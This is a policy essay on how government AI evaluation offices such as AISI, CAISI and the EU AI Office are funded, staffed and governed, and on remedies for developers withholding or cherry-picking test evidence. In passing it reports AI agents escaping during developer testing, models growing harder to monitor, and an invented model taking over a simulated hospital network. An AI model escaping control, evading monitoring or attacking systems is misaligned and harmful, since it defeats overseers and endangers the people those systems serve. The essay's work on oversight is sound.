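Published figures for the two budgets are mostly consistent once differences in what they cover are taken into account. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer puts AISI's at almost six times CAISI's. Mint's *AI oversight* gives both AISI's annual budget and a much larger sum that AISI received in 2025.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
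|---|---|---|
| $10 million | What Congress gives the American centre each year | Associated Press |
| About $15 million | That sum plus half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years | Transformer |
| About £66 million | AISI's annual budget | Mint |
| £240 million | Money the government gave AISI in 2025, probably for several years | Mint |
| £360 million | Total government backing for AISI | The Indian Express |

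The Indian Express, republishing a New York Times article, converts £360 million to about $480 million. At that rate, AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million, nearly nine times the American centre's $10 million and just under six times its $15 million. The two comparisons therefore differ mainly because Transformer counted the loan. The £240 million would last about three and a half years at £66 million a year, so it isn't comparable to a single year's American budget.

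Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had. This is suggestive but not a fair count of what CAISI found, because the companies wrote the documents and some of CAISI's results may be secret.

A larger budget lets the office hire people who can disagree with a developer on technical grounds, but it doesn't make the office independent, because whoever provides the money can take it away.

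### Testers who used to work for developers

Many AISI staff previously worked for AI developers. The institute had roughly 100 staff in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express. A Mint columnist lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among their former employers and says many took a pay cut to join.

AISI would test models less well without former AI company staff. Someone who has trained a leading model knows how to bring out its abilities and which records the company is likely to keep. She would think to ask whether a reported score was the lowest of ten runs. But she may also share her old colleagues' assumptions about which dangers are serious, or own stock that would lose value if AISI published a damaging report.

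The bias could also go against the company. Mint's columnist says that AISI staff talk privately about their worries over new systems and that many want governments to intervene more. A researcher who left a developer because she thought it was reckless might interpret a doubtful result too harshly. Hiring only from universities would not avoid bias, since academics also have opinions about AI companies and some have taken money from them.

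Governments use three main rules to manage such conflicts. **Recusal** bars an official from taking part in decisions where she has a conflict. **Divestment** requires her to sell the shares or other interests that cause the conflict. A **cooling-off period** makes her wait before working on matters involving a former employer, or before taking certain jobs after leaving government.

American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Ethics rules generally bar new employees from working on specific matters involving a former employer for a year, though their agency can permit exceptions. In Britain, civil servants must declare conflicts of interest, and the government can make senior officials wait up to two years before taking some outside jobs or lobbying their old colleagues.

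These rules are awkward for an office that tests only a handful of companies' models. Suppose eight people at an office can run its hardest cyber tests, and three of them came from Anthropic. If those three step aside when the office tests an Anthropic model, the work is left to the five who know the least about how Anthropic builds models. A one-year recusal can also cover several model releases. An Anthropic employee who joined an evaluator on 1 April 2026 and stepped aside for a year would have missed Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within the first six months.

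Recusal is even harder for a director. If Burns had kept his job and recused himself from everything involving Anthropic, CAISI would have needed someone else to lead its work on one of the most important developers it assessed.

A tester who owns shares in a private developer may need that developer's cooperation to sell them, because private companies usually restrict when employees and former employees can sell. Selling them would remove her financial interest, but she would still know the people whose model she is testing.

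Little is public about how evaluation offices apply these rules. When Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of AISI's predecessor in 2023, the government said he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies building the kind of models the office would examine. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish a record of which testers have stepped aside from which evaluations. An office could state in each report how many testers stepped aside, without naming them, so that readers could see whether the rule is ever used.

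A dispute in September 2026 raised the same problem at a different public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the AI minister whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

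An evaluation office should not let someone who holds shares in a developer lead a test of that developer's model, even if a colleague signs the report. But banning all hiring from developers would make the office more dependent on them, because its staff would have to ask the companies how their models work.

### Two American bills

American lawmakers have focused mainly on the centre's money and legal status. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI's role into law, making it harder for a later administration to reorganise or ignore the centre. According to Transformer, the bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more powers.

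Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do what it already does "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A permanent legal role might also help CAISI recruit, but it would not necessarily have prevented the events of 2026. Transformer's description of the bill mentions neither a fixed term for the director nor a duty to publish. A president could dismiss the head of a permanent office or tell the office to keep quiet unless the law said otherwise.

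The draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, slightly more than AISI's annual budget. It would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice, and CAISI would still have no power over a model's release.

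By July, the draft had little chance of passing in that Congress because most Democrats objected to how widely it would override state AI laws. Its drafters were trying to pass parts of it separately. Some lawmakers had also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department, since the Commerce Department's mission is to promote growth. But moving it to the War Department would probably bring more secrecy, and the centre's main problem in 2026 was that it could not publish.

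*Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argues that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity. OpenAI has also asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. The company may sincerely value good testing, and it may also prefer a civilian office it knows to security officials who could hold up its releases. Its support is useful to CAISI, but an evaluator that needs a developer it assesses to lobby for its budget has another reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

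Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it would usually need in the Senate, but that the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto would be much harder to get. He suggests attaching AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. A spending bill, for example, could require CAISSI to publish its assessments with dangerous details removed. Congress could also hold hearings on the halted reports without Trump's signature.

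### The case for a regulator separate from AISI

In Britain, MPs have proposed keeping AISI as an adviser and creating a separate body to enforce the rules. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, praises AISI but concludes that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including no agreed risk limits and no power to stop a dangerous release.

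The House of Commons select committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes how the committee would divide the work. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from AISI. A new regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to demand independent checks of developers' claims, pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already in use.

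There are good reasons to separate the job of approving models from the job of investigating the harm they cause. If AISI had approved a model that later helped someone attack a hospital, its staff would have to investigate a disaster their own approval had made possible. Even in good faith, they might find it hard to see what they had missed. Congress accepted a similar argument in 1974, when it made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, fully independent of the Transportation Department. The board could hardly criticise the department's aviation regulator freely while it was part of the department itself.

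A developer may also speak more openly to a scientist who cannot ban its product, although this advantage would shrink if AISI passed everything it learned to the regulator. If ministers set the limits, voters know whom to blame for limits that are too strict or too lax.

The campaign group ControlAI would instead make AISI an independent regulator with the power to license developers. This would give legal authority to people who already understand the models, whereas a separate regulator would have to compete with AISI and the companies for technical staff. But if AISI became the regulator, each of its findings could be the first step towards a ban. Developers' lawyers would then have reason to contest its methods at every stage, and the public would find it harder to separate a test result from the decision AISI wanted to defend.

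The objection to any office without power is that people will ignore it. Nobody in the federal government had a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and its experience in June 2026 supports the objection. That month its parent department, Commerce, cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

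AISI has no more power than CAISI, but ministers have quoted its findings to businesses and Parliament, and Burnham responded to its letter within a day. An office without power can therefore be heard if the people in charge want to listen, but this offers little reassurance about what happens when they don't.

A law could require decision-makers to respond to the office without giving the office any power over their decisions. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot order an airline to change its aircraft, but the Transportation Secretary must reply to its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any. Parliament could similarly require the new regulator to publish a response whenever AISI reports that a model has crossed an agreed limit. AISI would still make no recommendation, and the regulator could allow the release as long as it publicly explained why.

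The committee's proposed regulator would not by itself change who controls AISI. Ministers could still choose which questions it studies, set its budget, and decide whether to publish an embarrassing result. To protect AISI from ministers, the bill would also need to give AISI's director a fixed term and let the institute publish without a minister's approval.

The government has not ruled out legislation. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan said in August that he would look at regulation if it became the right way to keep the public safe, but did not want to obsess over the mechanism. The mechanism matters more to AISI than to the minister, because he can already ask for AISI's findings and AISI cannot insist that he publish them.

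## Ways to check findings that rest on developers' data

An office that can publish freely still knows only what developers have let it see. The European Union has responded by giving its AI Office the legal power to demand evidence. Other remedies use outside auditors or make an evaluator's reports easier for readers to check. Most of these remedies are still proposals, and none fully solves the problem.

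### The EU's power to demand evidence

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, request information from companies that provide general-purpose models and test their models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* reproduces the first power, which covers the records the Act requires providers to keep and any other information the Commission needs to judge whether they are complying. The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the second, stronger power. The AI Office can test a model if the company's documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, but it must first consult a board of member states.

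The Commission can require a developer to say how many runs lie behind a reported score, whereas AISI can only ask. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The word "incomplete" matters because a developer that sends only the lowest of ten runs has given a correct but incomplete answer.

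The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how an Article 92 test would work. The Commission can ask for every kind of access that the company's own employees have, which can include access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and the computers that run it. The company must not impose limits that seriously hamper the test. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logging, so that it cannot see the testers' questions and train its next model to answer them. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

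In theory, these terms would solve most of AISI's problems with model versions, shallow access and short deadlines. But there is no public sign that the AI Office has used Article 92 yet.

The AI Office began with requests for information, the first of which went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq dates them 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents AI providers and probably saw the requests.) One set covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

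The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says officials had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission wanted more detail, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings before the end of the year or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

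The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act exempts some research, though Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption is broad, the Commission's powers will be weakest before release, which is when AISI most wants evidence.

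Even a strong legal power has two other limits. Officials have to know roughly what to ask for, as the FAA's experience with Boeing's simulator session showed. The public also gains little directly, because the Commission generally may not disclose business secrets it obtains for its proceedings. For example, a British reader who doubts an AISI report cannot check it against what Anthropic told the Commission.

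American states have concentrated on making companies publish plans and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to do both, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These rules help with incidents that evaluators would otherwise never hear about, but they help less with misleading test scores, because neither law gives state officials a power like Article 92's to test models themselves.

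### Four levels of assurance

Private auditors could check developers' evidence too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should see confidential material and then publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do. They define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much an audit could have caught. Their estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

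| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts and answers from several versions, with filters on and off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
| 2, moderate | Months; some internal access, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
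| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception and selective disclosure | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

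AISI's pre-release tests look most like level 1. AISI may exceed that level in some respects, since developers have shown it details of their safeguards, but it usually has only weeks with a model and must trust the company about which version it has. Addressing the lowest-of-ten problem requires level 2, at which auditors would repeat some of the company's tests, read samples of its logs, and check whether the audited model's answers have the same statistical pattern as those of the model on sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading systems, and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies.

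The levels also make a reassuring result easier to interpret. "We found no sign that the model can carry out a novel attack" means much less at level 1 than at level 3, but a press release could use the same words in both cases. If AISI printed the level beside each finding, a minister could tell the difference without reading the technical report.

An accurate audit of one model can also give a false picture of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers have many versions in use at once, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, and that a new tool or a looser filter can make a recent audit obsolete. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to treat it as expired when those conditions change.

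One proposal is that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors follow a version of this rule: if they can't get enough evidence, they must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. AISI could adopt the rule without any new law. It might write, "The developer would not let us test the model without its filters, so we cannot rule out that it can do this." Reporting this as a finding would make refusal less attractive to a developer who hopes that missing results will be taken as good ones.

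Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to be careful with their timetable, which assumed heavy investment. Their descriptions of what each level would miss don't raise the same concern, because they do not flatter the industry's present work.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

An auditor who depends on a company for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would forbid auditors at level 3 from taking payment from the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes arranging this in the United States through a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies, and decide which auditor examines which company.

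This resembles the Gujarat reform, but the clearinghouse's fee scheme is voluntary, while Gujarat's factories were legally required to be audited. A company with something to hide could stay out. Government buyers or insurers might discourage this by requiring an audit from the clearinghouse, so that staying out would cost the company money.

The clearinghouse would also need protection from politicians. The memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It proposes that private auditors do the testing under government supervision. That would help, because the White House could not simply tell a private auditor to stop work, as officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. But whoever controls the clearinghouse could still accredit friendly auditors or give little work to those that cause trouble. Assigning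 qualified auditors at random would limit this, if there were enough of them.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company as evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was interested in a similar arrangement. On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. NPR reports that they promised to monitor their systems' abilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

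An evaluator who works inside the company could notice things that a visiting one would miss. She might learn that engineers had retrained a model after AISI tested it, or that an internal test had gone badly and nobody had mentioned it. Boeing's authorized representatives had this advantage too, but some of them didn't pass on what they knew. The rules on what an embedded evaluator must report, and to whom, therefore matter at least as much as her being inside the company.

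Accenture also has a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic, which involves promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses. A damaging report could make those tools harder to sell. According to NPR, neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title. An evaluator can attend every company meeting and still have nothing that would persuade an outsider. To produce evidence, she must be able to choose what to examine, keep a record that others can check, and publish conclusions the company dislikes. Accenture's staff may have these rights, but the announcement of "employee-like access" doesn't establish that they do, since employees usually need permission to publish anything.

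Readers can also check who has the power to end an evaluator's access. A developer can turn AISI away before the next release, and in September Washington asked two developers to do so. In the EU, a company that cut off an Article 92 test would risk a fine. Embedded evaluators depend on a contract, so it matters how long the contract lasts and whether the company can cancel it after a bad report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that at present the companies "have all the bargaining power".

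An easy improvement would be to announce publicly when an embedded evaluator stops working with an AI company. A listed American company must tell investors within four business days when its auditor resigns or is dismissed. AI companies could promise the same for embedded evaluators, and let the evaluators give their own account of what happened.

### A model access statement

Evaluators can help readers judge their evidence by saying how they got it, as some private ones already do. SecureBio disclosed that it had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra, received four, and narrowed its assessment as a result. It added that, under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

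A government office could print a similar statement at the front of every report. The table shows a possible statement for Heron, the invented model that took over a simulated hospital network in 6 of 20 attempts.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron, release candidate 3. The developer says it will sell this version. We have not confirmed this. |
| Dates | 2 to 19 March, 14 working days. We asked for 20. |
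| Depth of access | Prompts, answers and full reasoning traces, with filters on and off. No access to internals. |
| Information refused | Logs of the developer's own hacking tests. It cited trade secrets. |
| Number of runs | We ran the hospital test 20 times and report every run. The developer says it ran its own test ten times. It sent us one result. |
| Developer review | The developer had five days to read the draft. It could ask us to remove secrets but could not block publication. |
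| Changes after review | We removed one paragraph on how an attack worked and corrected one date. No finding changed. |

From these lines, a reader would know to distrust the developer's single result, because nine others are missing. She would also be less reassured by what the office didn't find, because it had only 14 of the 20 days it asked for.

The statement takes almost no effort to write, but it is hard to get developers to agree to it because they don't want to be listed as having "refused". AISI would find this easier if other countries' institutes used the same form, because no developer could then complain of being singled out or get a more discreet report by going to a different institute.

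An access statement shows where evidence is missing but doesn't supply it, and it covers only published reports. AISI could also show readers how many reports are missing by publishing a yearly count of how many models it asked to test, how many it received and how many it reported on. The count wouldn't need to name any models, so it should be compatible with the government's refusal to give a running commentary.

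### Registered plans and repeated tests

Medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance since 2005, so that they cannot hide a disappointing trial. An evaluation office could likewise file a dated plan before testing a model, listing the tasks, the number of runs, the computing budget and the score that would count as worrying. If publishing the plan early would help the developer prepare, the office could first publish only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word, and release the plan with the results.

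The plan would hold staff to their thresholds. But testers often learn most by improvising, so the office should remain free to depart from the plan, as long as it reports which tests it had planned and which it added later.

Developers could register their own tests too, as pesticide companies now do with their studies in the EU. A developer that had registered ten runs would find it hard to send AISI only the lowest score. But it could try ten setups in private and register only the one that scored lowest. Pesticide laboratories also have to register studies, whereas a developer runs its tests on its own computers, so no outside laboratory can contradict it. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for how a company uses its computing power, which could expose large amounts of unexplained work. They admit that this is technically hard. A few hacking tests would also be easy to miss among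 a large developer's other uses.

A second institute would catch some of what registration misses by repeating some of AISI's tests. If it repeated a fifth of them, chosen at random, a developer that supplied a weakened version of one model would have a 20% chance of facing a repeat test. If the developer did this with five models, the chance of facing at least one repeat test would be 67%. The weakened version might still go undetected if its scores differed only slightly from the real model's.

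This works only if the second institute gets the model separately. If the developer sends both institutes the same weakened version, they will reach the same wrong conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars in the United States, avoids this problem by buying most of its test cars from dealers. An AI institute could sign up as an ordinary customer after the model is released. It could then repeat tests of the public version, but not tests that require the developer to turn off its filters.

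Governments can also limit these checks. An American institute might be able to repeat AISI's test of a new OpenAI model, but officials could forbid it to publish the result. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal right to access a model, but is limited in what it can share. For now, open models such as Kimi K3 are the easiest to retest because any institute can download them. Independent checks are also least needed for these models, because the developer doesn't control access.

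### Protected channels for company staff

The remedies so far work badly when nobody outside the company knows that a document exists. An employee is the most likely person to reveal one. In August 2026 the AI Office opened an anonymous inbox for people who work with AI providers, including engineers and contractors. According to Help Net Security, officials can use it to ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. This matters because a first tip is often too vague to use.

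The office also has a complaints form for the public, but it isn't anonymous and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel. A member of the public who suspects that a developer has hidden a test result therefore has no obvious form to use, and probably lacks the evidence to support a complaint.

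Anonymity does not fully protect staff who report problems. If six people attended the meeting where a manager decided to leave out nine of the ten runs, the company will have a short list of suspects however secure the inbox is. Staff also need a law against retaliation. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation when they report a catastrophic danger to federal authorities or the state's attorney general. It does not mention foreign governments, so an engineer in San Francisco would take a bigger risk by writing to AISI instead.

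Brundage and colleagues go further at their highest level, where they propose bounties for employees who expose hidden computing. These would attract more tips, including some from people with a grudge or a mistaken theory. An office should treat a tip as a reason to request a particular document or run a particular test, and publish only what it can confirm.

### Secrets, cooperation and small offices

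Developers can reasonably object that some evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to share. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven ways outside testing could go wrong, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, and accounts that keep working after the test ends. It recommends giving evaluators only the access each test needs, for a limited time. Google supported the work. The paper covers private evaluators rather than government ones, but these precautions would suit both.

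The usual answer is tiered disclosure, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends. Everyone would see the findings and the access statement, while a few trusted outsiders would see the rest and say publicly whether the findings follow from it. Britain already oversees its intelligence agencies in a similar way, with a few MPs and peers on the Intelligence and Security Committee examining secret work on behalf of Parliament.

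The EU's rules contain a more detailed model. If the Commission accuses an AI company of breaking the law, it will generally show the complete file only to named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company. The Commission can make them read the documents on its premises. For three years after the investigation, these experts must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor. The rules are meant to let the company defend itself without learning other firms' secrets, but an evaluation office could use similar terms for a panel of outside reviewers.

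Secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer that even its owner cannot read, may eventually reduce the need for trust. If a developer put its model inside one and AISI added its test questions, AISI could not copy the model and the developer could not see the questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Nobody has shown that the method works for a long hacking test on a leading model. No one seems to have tested whether the public trusts a summary more when a few cleared experts vouch for the full version, either.

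Companies may also stop volunteering information once the law can force them to provide it. Their lawyers may insist on answering only the question asked, and an engineer who would once have phoned AISI about an odd result may wait for a formal request.

Early evidence from Brussels on whether legal compulsion discourages voluntary disclosure is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers were about to take effect, so the prospect of compulsion evidently did not stop them and may have encouraged them. But the Commission later found the information they volunteered inadequate. A sensible law would require developers to disclose a few basics, such as the model version, all runs of any dangerous-capability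 test and any serious incident, and leave the rest to cooperation. No one will know whether developers would still offer AISI extra help under such a law until some country tries it.

A small office with strong powers might also receive more documents than it can read. If 30 companies each sent 500 pages, one person reading 100 pages a day would need 150 working days to read them all. The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but few national institutes have anything similar. The experts convened by Jackson and colleagues thought AI evaluation was already under-resourced.

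Random sampling can reveal some of the results that a developer leaves out. If 1% of a developer's 10,000 test logs show dangerous behaviour that it failed to report, an office that reads 300 logs at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one log does, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find repeated failures to report, but the office would probably need a tip from an employee to find a single hidden result. Sampling also works only if the developer has handed over a complete set of logs.

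An office could ask an AI model to read everything, and Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The office should at least avoid using the assessed developer's own model and have people check a sample of the summaries against the originals.

The table sets out which failure each remedy addresses and which it leaves.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failures it leaves |
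|---|---|---|
| Power to demand information | Missing or selected documents | Documents that nobody knows to ask for; evidence the public can't see |
| Power to test the model | A weakened version, shallow access or too little time | Another government's ban; doubt about whether the law covers unreleased models |
| Audits at higher levels | Cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice | Sophisticated deception, except at levels that may not yet be feasible |
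| Clearinghouse | Auditors who fear losing a client | Companies that opt out; political control of the clearinghouse |
| Embedded evaluators | Changes and internal results that visitors would miss | Conflicts of interest; access that the company may be able to end |
| Access statement | Readers who can't tell how good the evidence was | The gaps themselves; developers' claims that the office can't confirm |
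| Registered test plans | Shifting thresholds and unreported runs | Private trials before registration |
| Repetition by a second institute | Mistakes, and versions made to look safer | The same misleading version sent to both; tests that need filters off |
| Protected staff channels | Results hidden inside the company | Secrets that nobody reports; staff whom the company can identify |
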